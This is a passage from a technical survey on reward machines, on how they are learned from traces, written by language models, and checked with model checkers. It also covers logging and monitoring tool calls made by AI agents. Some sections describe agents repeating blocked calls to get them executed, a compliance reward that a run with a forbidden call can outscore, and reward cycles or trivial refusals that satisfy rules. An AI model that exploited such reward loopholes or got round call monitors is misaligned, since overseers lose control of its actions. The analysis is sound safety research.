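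In experiments, symbolic reward machines did better than standard reinforcement learning and as well as ordinary reward machines with a labelling function. As with joint inference, the learned machine provably converges to one that gives the right rewards on every run that can occur, if the agent never stops exploring and the user's list contains the conditions the true reward depends on.

Because the variables keep their meaning, an engineer can write a specification about them. Suppose the office extends from $x = 6$ to $x = 9$, and the agent has earned the delivery reward at 6.2 and 8.7 and nothing at 5.1 and 9.4. Any lower bound above 5.1 and up to 6.2 fits these data, and the solver might choose 5.5. The specification requires the machine to reward deliveries only inside the office. An SMT solver can test whether any $x$ satisfies the machine's condition but lies outside the office,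 and will return a point such as $x = 5.7$. The agent can then go there and find out whether the environment gives the reward. The traces had left this undetermined, as they had for the labels that never occurred in OfficeWorld. Krug and Neider also fill gaps by default, so the machine stays in its state and gives a reward of 0 where no learned condition applies.

Numeric comparisons make checking the machine alone only modestly harder. The machine and the specification contain finitely many comparisons, such as $x \ge 5.5$ and $x \ge 6$. A program can treat each one as a proposition and use the SMT solver to remove impossible combinations, such as an $x$ that is at least 6 but below 5.5. The number of machine states is still finite, so the search ends. Including a model of the environment is much harder because each step then changes the numbers. In general, no algorithm can decide whether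 real-valued variables ever reach a forbidden region, even if every step follows simple piecewise linear rules. Engineers therefore have to restrict the model, limit the number of steps or settle for an approximation.

Symbolic conditions also depend on a vocabulary, but it consists of variables instead of propositions. If the environment state consists of the robot's coordinates, no formula over $x$ and $y$ can express that a visitor is present. If the state is a camera image, the variables are pixel values, and setting a range for each of thousands of pixel values doesn't describe a visitor either. The approach is most convincing where the raw variables already mean something to people, such as speeds, temperatures or distances. For images, somebody still has to train a detector on examples labeled with agreed names.

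### Counting without a limit

No choice of propositions or conditions lets a finite machine count without limit. Suppose a robot should get a reward of 1 for each requested coffee it delivers, and any number of requests can be outstanding. A machine with $n$ states must be in the same state after two different numbers of requests between 0 and $n$, say 3 and 5. From then on it gives the same rewards in both cases, so it either rewards a fourth delivery after only 3 requests or fails to reward one after 5. LTL has the same limitation, so no LTL formula over "request" and "delivery" can express the requirement "never more deliveries than requests".

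Researchers have proposed reward automata with counters. A pushdown automaton could also keep this count by adding an item to its stack for each request and removing one for each delivery. An algorithm can still decide whether a machine with one stack ever gives reward after a bad prefix of an LTL safety formula. If the specification also needs a stack, no algorithm can decide containment in general. If the machine has two counters that it can test for zero, such as one for coffee and one for mail, no algorithm can decide in general even whether it ever reaches a given state.

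For many tasks, capping the count is enough. A machine that counts up to ten open requests needs eleven states, and an ordinary model checker can search all of them. The designer then has to decide what should happen when an eleventh request arrives.

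## Language models as authors of machines and propositions

The learners described so far need traces from an agent and, usually, a predefined set of propositions. A language model can write both the machine and its propositions from a short description of the task. This saves a lot of exploration, but there are no recorded rewards to check the machine against. An early method for turning a language model's text into automata used model checking to look for mistakes.

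### Instructions as automata

Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, describe GLM2FSA, an algorithm that works in three steps:

1. It asks GPT-3 for the steps of a task such as crossing the road at a traffic light. GPT-3 answers with four: locate the light, wait for it to turn green, look both ways, and cross if no cars are coming.
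2. A grammar parser picks out the verb phrases and a few keywords, such as "if", "wait" and "until".
3. Each step becomes a state. A plain instruction leads to the next state. "Wait" adds a loop that lasts until its condition holds, and "if" adds an arrow that the automaton can follow only when its condition is true.

The result is a controller that reads propositions about its surroundings and outputs actions, whereas a reward machine outputs rewards. Checking the controller against a model of the road therefore shows what the pedestrian will do, not just what an agent would be rewarded for doing.

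The model checker NuSMV searches the product of the controller and the road model. For the traffic light, the specification is

$$\text{traffic light} \wedge \Box\Diamond(\text{green} \wedge \neg \text{car}) \to \Diamond\, \text{goal}.$$

If there is a light, and moments with a green light and no car keep recurring, the pedestrian must eventually get across. The first controller failed because it never approached the crossing, a step the road model required. The second looked correct but also failed, because it waited for the green light and then for a gap in the traffic without checking the light again. If the light turned red during the second wait, the pedestrian crossed on red, and in the road model the goal cannot be reached after that.

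The user then asked GPT-3 to revise the steps so that crossing required both conditions at once. The new fourth step was to cross if no cars are coming and the light is green, and this version passed. Yang and colleagues also have an automatic repair method that prompts for substeps until the controller passes and then removes the unnecessary ones. In the traffic-light example, though, a person interpreted each counterexample and wrote the next prompt.

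The specification has no rule about crossing on red, so catching that mistake depended on the road model. The NuSMV code in the paper's appendix uses a simpler model, in which only crossing in front of a car leads to a dead end. The code also appears to contain an error that sends a pedestrian at a red light to the state for roads without lights, where they cross at the next gap in traffic. That controller would pass under the simpler model.

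### A generator, a critic and a reward machine

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward machine. A generator model drafts the machine from a description and an image of the environment. A critic model looks for missing cases, unnecessary states and rewards an agent could exploit, and the generator then revises its draft. A person can replace the critic in any round.

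For each event in the machine, the generator also writes a labelling function, a short Python function that reads the simulator's internal data and returns true or false. Each machine state has an instruction, such as "pick up a blue key", which a language model converts into a vector. The agent's policy takes this vector as an input, so it can reuse a skill when another machine contains a similar instruction.

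In the DoorKey task, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The generated machine gives a reward of 0.2 for getting the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal, and it subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before the door is open. The agent also receives the environment's own reward, but only at the goal.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of environment, with three runs for each result:

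- In MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles, the agent solved three long tasks with nearly perfect reward. The comparison methods made no progress on them.
- In Craftium, a 3D world resembling Minecraft, it learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. The same learning algorithm without the machine hardly got started.
- On most of five robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, it succeeded more often than an agent that received only the final reward.
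- In XLand-MiniGrid, one agent learned ten tasks at once and kept a high success rate. In a separate test, an agent solved a new task composed of familiar steps without further training.

These are good results for learning speed, and they go beyond simple gridworlds. The checks on the machines were mostly informal. A person confirmed the DoorKey machine after three rounds of revision. In another puzzle, a person pointed out that the machine ignored a dropped key, and in a third, a person asked for more intermediate rewards. For the robot arm, a person rescaled the rewards because the agent grasped objects without moving them. A language model graded the 1,000 XLand machines, and no person corrected any of them. The grader came from the same family, Qwen3, as one of the strongest generators.

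Creus Castanyer and colleagues mention formal verification only as future work, but it could catch an error in one of their printed machines. They prove that a machine's rewards leave the best policy unchanged if, among other conditions, no cycle through its states has a positive total reward. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but the printed robot-arm machine does not. It gives a reward of 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then subtracts 0.40 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial state. Each round of approaching, grasping and releasing therefore adds 0.20. Fifteen rounds add 3.00, more than the 2.90 that the machine gives for completing the task once. They don't report an agent repeating this cycle, but a standard graph search of the machine's five states would find it immediately.

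Two other printed machines fail the even simpler test of running the intended sequence and adding up the rewards. In the Craftium machine, the rewards for stone, iron and diamond are on a transition that only wood can trigger, so the machine, read literally, rewards only wood. In a puzzle with two locked doors, the machine gives a reward of 1 for picking up a ball in the last room. But entering that room moves the machine to its final state, so an agent that enters before picking up the ball never receives that reward. Agents learned both tasks anyway, perhaps because the environment's own reward compensated for the missing rewards or because the program that ran differs from the printed text.

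### Learning what the propositions mean

ARM-FM's labelling functions look up the positions and types of objects in the simulator. A robot with a camera has no such data, so it needs another way to recognise when a proposition is true.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on labelled recordings of runs. Once the classifier recognises the individual propositions, the agent can compute its own rewards for any reward machine that uses them, including machines for tasks that no recording shows. They test this in GeoGrid, an 8 by 8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours, and on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes.

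Rewards can still be too rare for an agent to find by chance. For each proposition, the method therefore also learns two value functions, which estimate how close the agent is to making the proposition true and how close it is to making it false. With five propositions, this takes ten functions. The method combines them by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". If $V_{\Diamond\varphi}(s)$ is the resulting estimate for a transition's condition $\varphi$, the value of being in environment state $s$ and machine state $u$ is roughly

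$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{\langle u,u',\varphi,r\rangle} V_{\Diamond \varphi}(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big),$$

where the maximum runs over the transitions out of $u$, and $v(u')$ is a rough value for the next machine state. The minimum can be too optimistic. An agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to "red" and close to "triangle", but the red triangle may be on the other side of the map. The estimate only guides exploration, and the machine still determines the task reward.

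In GeoGrid, the agent learned from 5,000 runs of random moves and then completed three tasks in 94% to 100% of episodes. For the robot arm, Li and colleagues steered the arm by hand for 350 runs, none of which involved handling more than one box for long. The agent still learned to pick up all three boxes in order. It revealed and lifted a green box, which could be hidden in a drawer, in 61% of episodes. Methods that learned whole tasks from the same recordings, without breaking the tasks into propositions, had almost no success.

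The dataset is small compared with those used for large robot models, but its 5,000 runs of 100 steps each still contain half a million labelled steps. A hand-written program labelled them. Without such a program, people or another model would have to label the recordings.

### Asking a vision-language model

In *RM-VLM*, the vision-language model Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, first writes a set of propositions for all the tasks in an environment and then a machine for each task. It also labels the recordings by answering one question at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?", about frames from a recording. A small network then learns to imitate these answers, because calling the large model at every step would be too slow.

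In GeoGrid and in a 3D room where the agent collects boxes and balls, the labels were almost perfect. In a robot scene with a drawer, a window and a cube, their quality depended heavily on the question:

| Proposition | True in | Model correct | Always answering "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% of frames | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% |
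| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 63.9% |

The model did worse on the window than a program that always answers "no". The locks were easy because a locked handle is red, but a fully open window differs from a partly open one only in how far the handle has moved.

The agent sometimes learned a good policy despite poor labels. The method tracks a probability for each machine state, as Prob-IRM does, but also uses facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer must be unlocked before it can open. This raised the success rate from 59% to 98% on the task of opening the drawer and the window. On the task of closing and locking both, the agent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% with the true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same imperfect labels, so the labels alone don't explain the low figure.

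The generated machines matched machines written by experts in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six were malformed. The comparison checked which label sequences of up to 15 steps complete the task, after the model itself had translated its propositions into the experts' vocabulary. Breaking each task into independent parts was important, because the model failed in all 30 runs on three of the four robot tasks when it had to write a single machine for the whole task, even with the experts' propositions. The policies were trained on the expert-written machines, so the experiments support each part of the method separately but don't show how well an agent learns when the same model has written everything.

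### A specification from somebody else

Comparing a generated machine with an expert's machine is a thorough test, but whoever already has the expert's machine doesn't need the generated one. A specification is usually much shorter and can come from the person who wants the task done. One of the GeoGrid tasks is to visit all six objects, with red objects before blue ones and blue before green. The machine that Li and colleagues wrote for it has 10 states and 18 transitions. A person can express the ordering in four short formulas:

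$$\neg\text{blue}\ \mathcal{W}\ (\text{red} \wedge \text{circle}), \qquad \neg\text{blue}\ \mathcal{W}\ (\text{red} \wedge \text{triangle}),$$

$$\neg\text{green}\ \mathcal{W}\ (\text{blue} \wedge \text{circle}), \qquad \neg\text{green}\ \mathcal{W}\ (\text{blue} \wedge \text{triangle}).$$

The operator $\mathcal{W}$ is a weaker "until" that doesn't require its second condition ever to hold. The first formula, for example, forbids blue objects until the agent has visited the red circle. A containment check shows whether the machine rewards any sequence that breaks this order.

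Li and colleagues asked two of OpenAI's models to write reward machines for their four GeoGrid tasks, five times each. The o3 model got every machine right. GPT-4o got three tasks right, but on the remaining task it got one transition wrong in all five attempts. A person reading 18 transitions could easily miss the error. If the faulty transition lets the agent earn the reward in the wrong order, a model checker will find the error and return the sequence. If the transition withholds a reward the agent has earned, the containment check passes, and only a test of the intended sequences reveals the error.

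A failed check is easier to interpret for a machine generated by a language model than for one inferred from rewards. An inferred machine may fail because the environment rewards the forbidden sequence. A generated machine does not describe an existing reward, so either the machine is wrong or the specification is too strict. The counterexample can serve directly as a correction to the language model.

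This argument for formal checking seems to me to depend almost entirely on who writes the specification.

Suppose a language model interprets "red objects before blue ones" as requiring only one red object before the first blue one. It writes a machine that rewards the order red circle, blue circle, red triangle, and so on. If the same model also writes the specification, it will probably write $\neg\text{blue}\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{red}$, and the machine will pass. The four formulas above would have exposed the mistake at the second object.

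The check is more likely to catch a misread task when the machine and the specification are written independently. Suppose a person and a model each misread one task in twenty. If their errors are independent, both misread the same task about once in 400, and the check passes only if their misreadings are compatible. If one model writes both the machine and the specification from a single reading, a misreading can pass once in twenty. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is doubtful for models with similar training data. LARL-RM can discard a language model's advice when the environment's rewards contradict it, but that correction isn't available when a generated machine supplies the reward itself.

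A person who writes the specification is still not fully independent of the language model if it chose the propositions. GLM2FSA had an early form of this problem. For a task about restarting a modem and a router, Yang and colleagues built the model of the devices from an internet provider's instructions, and the check showed that GPT-3 had left out two waiting periods. But the instructions and GPT-3's output used different phrases, so the algorithm used GPT-3 to decide which ones meant the same thing. If GPT-3 wrongly matched two phrases, the algorithm would merge two different actions and check a task that neither source described.

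It is therefore safest for a person to set the propositions and the specification, with examples of when each proposition is true, before a model writes the machine. People who can't write LTL could judge example traces instead, as in Roy and Huang's method. This makes automatic generation somewhat less convenient, but it is still much less work than writing the whole machine.

### What the check leaves out of the labelling code

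Even a correct machine with an independent specification relies on labelling functions that the model checker does not check. In ARM-FM's puzzle with two locked doors, the function "entered_goal_room" returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. A comment in the code describes this as an example check. It may be right for the map in the experiment, but it doesn't test for rooms, walls or doors. If the goal room were on the right, a model checker could still prove that the machine rewards "entered_goal_room" only after both doors are open, even though the agent could receive that reward in the wrong room.

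The code also needs a rule for when two events are true at once. The robot-arm machine has two transitions from the initial state, one for being near the object and another for grasping it. One gives a reward of 0.20 and the other 0.40. A gripper holding an object is normally near it too, and the printed machine doesn't specify which transition takes priority. A model checker also needs such a rule, and its result holds only if the training program follows the same one.

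Ordinary software testing can cover part of this. A person can label a sample of recorded moments and compare the labels with the function's output. If 300 randomly chosen moments contain no error, the error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. For a rare proposition, the sample must include enough moments when it is true, since a function that always returns false would otherwise score well. The recordings also need to include runs of the trained agent, to catch cases like the missed decoration behind the pillar.

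## Software agents and industrial controllers

Most of the reward machines described so far came from gridworlds and simulated robots, and one came from thirsty mice in a maze. Software agents and industrial controllers already record what they do as sequences of named events. A software agent, meaning a language model that calls tools, logs calls such as "search" or "send refund". An industrial controller records the activity of its switches, sensors and valves. If these records can serve as traces, engineers could learn and check reward machines for a much wider range of work.

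Five studies from 2026 each cover part of learning reward machines and checking them against temporal-logic specifications. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (*Automata from Agent Traces*, 2026) and Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (*ATLAS*, 2026) learn automata from the logs of software agents. Elkoussy and Perez (*AgentLTL*, 2026) check such logs against temporal-logic formulas and turn the result into a reward. Chang and Khan (*Trace2ST*, 2026) reconstruct controller programs from recordings. Yan, Cui and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, 2026) train a simulated car with a reward machine.

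| Study | Learns an automaton? | Checks formulas? | Supplies a reward? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cho and colleagues | yes, of the agent's behaviour | no | no |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | yes, with probabilities | no | no |
| Elkoussy and Perez | no | yes, on one run at a time | yes |
| Chang and Khan | only for comparison | yes, simple rules on replayed runs | no |
| Yan and colleagues | no, they wrote it by hand | no | yes |

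### Tool calls as propositions

Tool calls make convenient propositions because the program that executes a call such as "send refund" also logs it, so the log shows whether the call took place. A robot, by contrast, needs a detector to determine whether it has reached the coffee, and the detector can be wrong. The list of tools is also finite, and developers have usually written it before anyone considers a specification. Cho and colleagues collected twelve public datasets of agents that serve customers, write code, browse the web or operate computers and phones. The datasets' vocabularies ranged from 6 to 42 activities.

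But a tool's name often leaves out important details. "Send refund" is the same proposition whether the agent refunds 5 dollars or 5,000, and whoever receives the money. Coding agents are even harder to write specifications for, because much of their work goes through a command line, where one tool can both list a folder and delete it. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues sorted 175 raw commands into seven categories, such as "search", "edit" and "execute". A specification that uses these categories can require an edit before the agent submits its work, but it cannot forbid deleting files outside the project.

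Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let a language model choose the categories. Their agent tests deliberately vulnerable computers for security weaknesses, and its log consists of typed commands and free-text output. The abstraction has three stages:

1. The language model reads all the runs and proposes categories for actions and for outcomes. An outcome category records how useful the output was and what it was about.
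2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and assigns one action category and one outcome category to every step.

A state-merging algorithm called Alergia then learns a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition. It merges two nodes of the prefix tree if similar events follow them with similar frequencies, so a state can reflect more of the history than just the last event. A weaker language model succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts with the best form of advice drawn from these chains and in 3 of 60 without advice, so the categories evidently kept information that matters for the task.

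A safety check may need information that the language model's categories omit. If the model puts reading a backup and deleting it into one category, "file access", no formula over the categories can forbid only the deletion. The model also chooses its categories after the runs, so a specification written beforehand may refer to events that have no category. An engineer could add the missing categories to the list before the third stage. The small number of runs also limits the check. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of 12 computers, and an action that the agent takes in one run out of twenty has a 36% chance of not appearing in any given set of 20 runs.

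Elkoussy and Perez use a first-order version of LTL whose propositions can refer to a tool call's arguments and result. Their formulas can also use "for every", as in "for every file named in the answer, the agent has read that file". Because any number of different file names can occur, a model checker has no fixed list of labels to search. They instead evaluate each formula on a single run, which contains only finitely many names, and a pass applies only to that run. A model checker can search every sequence accepted by a machine over tool names, but that search ignores the arguments.

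### An automaton with one step of memory

Cho and colleagues build their automata in three steps:

1. They arrange the recorded runs in a prefix tree.
2. They merge all nodes that the same activity leads to.
3. They delete every transition that occurred only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

This algorithm merges two nodes whenever their last activity is the same, whereas other state-merging algorithms require evidence that the nodes represent the same situation. The automaton always has one state per activity plus a start state, so vocabularies of 6 to 42 activities give 7 to 43 states. Building it takes at most about a tenth of a second.

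The merging rule causes false alarms in a safety check. Suppose a customer-service log contains two runs:

- verify identity, look up booking, refund
- look up booking, answer question

The second step merges the two "look up booking" nodes, and the merged state has transitions to both "refund" and "answer question". The automaton now also accepts "look up booking, refund". Suppose the specification is $\neg\text{refund}\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{verify}$, meaning no refund before a verification. A model checker returns "look up booking, refund" as a counterexample, although the only refund in the log came after a verification. The automaton's state no longer records the verification once the agent does anything else, so the automaton can pass this specification only if every path to "refund" goes through "verify identity". Rules about two successive activities don't have this problem, because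 each transition in the automaton comes from a real run.

Evaluating the formula on each recorded run is a simpler way to find out whether any of them broke the rule, and it gives no false alarms. The automaton is useful for suggesting possible violations that the recorded runs don't contain. The agent might give a refund after only looking up the booking, and an engineer can try to produce that situation in a test.

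Deleting rare transitions causes the opposite error. The merging step never removes a recorded run, so if the automaton passes a safety check after merging, no recorded run violates the property. Deletion, the third step, removes this guarantee. Suppose the agent once gave a refund immediately after greeting a customer, but in all other runs it verified the customer's identity just before the refund. The transition from "greet" to "refund" occurred once, and "greet" has other exits, so the algorithm deletes it. The automaton then passes the check even though the log contains a violation.

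This could easily happen. Suppose an agent makes such a mistake in one run out of a thousand, always through a transition that no other run uses. A set of 1,600 runs, the number used to learn the SWE-agent automaton, has a 20% chance of not containing the mistake and a 32% chance of containing it exactly once. With one-off transitions deleted, the automaton therefore misses the mistake 52% of the time. Deleting these transitions is reasonable for showing typical behaviour clearly, but an engineer checking safety should keep them.

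The automata work well for typical behaviour, following at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that had not been used to build them. A single automaton also followed every run of four language models on the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the order of calls more than the choice of model does. The test is not very demanding, though, because a run fits whenever each pair of successive activities has occurred before. The automata rejected almost all runs whose steps had been shuffled. Many safety rules concern missing steps, but when Cho and colleagues deleted a single activity from a run, the automaton for telecom customer service rejected only 61% of the altered runs.

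Cho and colleagues also used the automata to predict which runs would fail. The classifier's inputs included data on each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long the messages there were and how many errors occurred, as well as measures of how unusual the transitions were. They measured the quality of the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

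| Dataset | Task | Runs | States | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.94 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.90 |
| ATBench | runs labelled safe or unsafe | 1,000 | 15 | 0.89 |
| AgentNet | desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 0.89 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.80 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 2,166 | 27 | 0.77 |
| SWE-smith | coding, synthetic data | 500 | 10 | 0.70 |

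These figures are of little help in identifying dangerous sequences. How well a run fits the automaton predicts almost nothing on its own, with an AUROC of about 0.5. On tau2-bench, successful and failed runs produced automata with the same structure and differed only in how often they used each transition. A simple monitor for SWE-agent raised its alarm on average 32% of the way through a run, with an F1 score of 0.904, but an alarm on every run would score 0.914, because 84% of those runs fail.

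Most of the datasets record whether each run succeeded, which could serve as a reward at the last step. Methods that learn reward machines from observed rewards could therefore use these logs in principle, though nobody seems to have tried. The vocabulary might well be too coarse, since two runs can call the same tools in the same order but only one with the right arguments.

### Blocking a call before it runs

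An operator who already has a specification can apply it to the agent without learning an automaton. Before each tool call, Elkoussy and Perez's program adds the proposed call to the run so far and evaluates the formulas. If the result is a bad prefix, which no later call could repair, the program blocks the call. It can check liveness properties, such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation", only after the run.

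How much this protects depends on the setting. Under "block-and-warn", the program warns the agent but executes the call if the agent immediately repeats it exactly. The agents repeated the call after about 4% of the warnings about arguments and 1% of those about the order of calls. Under "soft-block", the program keeps refusing and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Only a setting that never lets a forbidden call through can guarantee a safety property, but Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping halfway through a transaction can itself do harm.

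They tested seven language models on twelve kinds of procedure with loops, branches and lists. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", so that the models could not guess the procedure. For each task, a program generated the formulas from one correct run.

| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct answers, no blocking | Correct answers, block-and-warn |
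| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% |

Compliance, a weighted share of satisfied rules explained below, rose for five of the seven models. The share of correct answers rose by 1.9 percentage points on average, but only because two models improved greatly; it fell for the other five.

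The formulas may have been too strict for these tasks. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs while satisfying only 15% of the rules about the overall order of calls. Models often sent several calls at once where the procedure required one after another, which need not affect the answer when the task is harmless arithmetic. In a hospital, skipping or postponing a check for dangerous drug interactions would matter even if the final recommendation were right. Rules generated from one correct run don't distinguish harmless departures from dangerous ones.

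The exact definitions of the propositions also matter. "Before(verify, refund)" compares only the first time each tool appears, so an agent that verifies one customer and then refunds three satisfies it. The proposition is false if either tool never appears, which means an agent that rightly refuses a refund fails the rule. The paper's appendix defines "called" as true if the tool appears anywhere in the run. Read literally, this definition would let an agent satisfy "every search is eventually followed by a citation" by citing first and searching afterwards.

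A rule can also hold trivially, as the containment check does for a reward machine that never gives a reward. In a separate experiment, agents had to find functions in 16 code repositories. The rule required every file or function named in an answer to appear in something the agent had read. A stricter prompt made more answers satisfy the rule, but 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's satisfying answers under that prompt were refusals, which name no files or functions.

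### A high score with a broken safety rule

Elkoussy and Perez combine the formulas into a compliance score. If rule $i$ has weight $w_i$ and $V$ is the set of rules the run violates, then

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}.$$

They used this score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 examples of 15 kinds of procedure. The whole reward was

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,A + 0.25\,e^{-d}.$$

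Here $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, and $d$ measures how much the calls differ from those in the reference run. An extra call adds 1 to $d$.

The model improved on two kinds of procedure that were absent from its training. It solved 3 of these 39 tasks before training and 18 afterwards, and its average compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. On tasks with unfamiliar tool names, the share of correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. These results show that the model learned more than a few fixed sequences of calls. But the gains can't all be attributed to the compliance score, because the reward also depended on correct answers and on staying close to the reference run.

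As a safety measure, the score has a serious weakness. One of the printed tasks has rules with a total weight of 46.5. A rule about which branch to take, including which tool is forbidden there, has a weight of 2. If a run breaks only that rule, its score is

$$1 - \frac{2}{46.5} \approx 0.957.$$

If a forbidden call also breaks a rule about how often the agent may use that tool, which has a weight of 3, the score is 0.892. A run that never calls the forbidden tool but makes two harmless calls in the wrong order scores lower, at 0.849. It breaks the rule about the overall order, which has a weight of 4, and a rule about that pair of calls, which has a weight of 3.

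The full training reward can have the same effect. An agent that follows the reference run exactly but reports the wrong number receives $0.5 + 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.775$. Suppose a second agent makes one additional, forbidden call, breaks both rules, and reports the right number. It receives

$$0.5 \times 0.892 + 0.25 + 0.25\,e^{-1} \approx 0.788.$$

Training would favour the second agent if these were the two runs to compare. In longer tasks with more rules, a single violation lowers the score even less.

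Giving the safety rule a larger weight could correct this. The weight would have to rise from 2 to more than 44.5, the combined weight of all the other rules, for every run that breaks the safety rule to have a lower compliance score than every run that respects it. Setting the whole reward to 0 after a violation, as the correct coffee machine does after a broken decoration, would be simpler. Elkoussy and Perez warn against treating a high score as sufficient certification. Their program also lists which rules a run broke, and for safety that list is more useful than the average.

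If the rules mention only a fixed set of tools, the construction by Camacho and colleagues could turn the rules' temporal-logic formulas into a reward machine. Before training begins, a model checker could then search for high-reward runs that contain a forbidden call.

### Controllers and timers

Chivilikhin and colleagues, as described earlier, inferred machines for a pick-and-place manipulator run by an industrial controller. Such a controller reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a short, repeating cycle. Plants often still have years of recorded inputs and outputs after losing the program. Chang and Khan ask whether a language model can write a replacement from these recordings alone. The model, Claude, receives a summary of the recording and writes a program. A simulator then runs the program on the recorded inputs, and Claude gets up to three checks that show where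 the program's outputs differ from the recorded ones.

For comparison, they also learned automata from the same recordings by state merging. They used 47 programs from public collections, each with a recording of 4,000 cycles of a tenth of a second, or less than seven minutes. The figures are the average share of cycles in which every output was right:

| Test | Learned automaton | Language model |
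| --- | --- | --- |
| The recording itself | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| New random inputs | 0.397 | 0.941 |
| Inputs designed to reach rare behaviour | 0.336 | 0.832 |
| Rare behaviour, after one more recording (31 programs) | 0.439 | 0.984 |

The automata fitted the recordings slightly better than the language model's programs but were wrong most of the time on new inputs, in large part because of timers. An automaton has no measure of elapsed time, so it has to count cycles with its states. A three-second timer, which takes one line in a program, takes 30 states, and two such timers that start independently can take up to 900. One learned automaton had 5,512 states. If a delay never occurred in the recording, the automaton has no states for it.

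These results are stronger evidence against this kind of automaton than against automata in general. The learner treated each combination of inputs as a separate symbol and returned the most frequent output where it had no data. Chivilikhin and colleagues let each transition test only a few inputs, so their automata should generalize better to new combinations. Clocks would help with the timers. *About Time* adds them to reward machines, and UPPAAL can check them. A reward for closing a valve within three seconds of an alarm would then need one clock instead of 30 states.

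A recording may not determine the right number for the clock. In one of three preliminary tests, the recording showed only that a delay lasted at least a certain time. The reconstructed program used 1 second where the original used 1.5, and it was right in only 70% of cycles on new inputs. Other errors were in parts of a program that the recording never reached, such as a counter that never hit its limit. A reconstructed pulse generator matched its recording perfectly but was right in only 13% of cycles on inputs designed to reach rare behaviour. One additional recording of the rare behaviour largely solved this problem for the language model. Learned reward machines have the same problem with label sequences that never occurred in their traces.

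Chang and Khan then checked the reconstructed programs against rules that someone else had written. Thirty of the programs came with 275 rules of the form "whenever this holds, that must hold", of which 201 concerned safety. The first reconstructions satisfied 250 of the 275 rules, and those made with the extra recording satisfied 271. The original programs satisfied 273. One of them, for example, allowed an operator to set a capacity limit below the number of items already counted. An exact reconstruction would therefore fail two rules, and changing it to satisfy them would make it a less accurate record of the plant, but perhaps a better controller.

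This comes close to learning a model and checking it against an independent specification, but the learned program controls a plant rather than outputting reward. Chang and Khan also tested the rules by replaying recorded inputs, so a rule that passed could still fail on inputs that were not recorded.

### A reward machine for highway driving

Yan and colleagues use a hand-written reward machine outside gridworlds and robot arms. A simulated car has to drive on a highway with two or more lanes, and join or leave it by a ramp. The machine has four states, for keeping a lane or changing lanes, each with or without a safe distance to the other cars. The reward is the car's speed divided by the desired speed in the two safe states and 0 in the two unsafe states.

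The current positions and speeds alone determine the machine's state, so an ordinary reward function could give the same rewards. The simulator also supplies the exact position of every car, so the experiment doesn't test how reliable the labels would be with real sensors.

Most of the safety comes from parts of the system other than the reward machine. Before the car acts, a program checks a table of safe actions and replaces any unsafe one. In a two-lane test where other cars sometimes forced their way into the lane, the full system completed 92.9% of episodes without a collision. That fell to 87.1% without the reward machine and to 38.8% without the group of specialised networks that choose among the safe actions.

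Yan and colleagues did not check the machine against a temporal-logic specification, and the printed conditions contain an error that even a simple check would have caught. The condition for a safe lane change has the form "near the lane boundary, or outside the target lane and at a safe distance from all four cars". Because "and" usually binds more tightly than "or", a car near the boundary meets this condition even when another car is too close. It also meets the condition for an unsafe lane change, so the formulas assign it two machine states with different rewards. The cause is probably a missing pair of brackets, and the program that ran may well be correct. A solver could have found the error by testing whether two of the four conditions can hold together.
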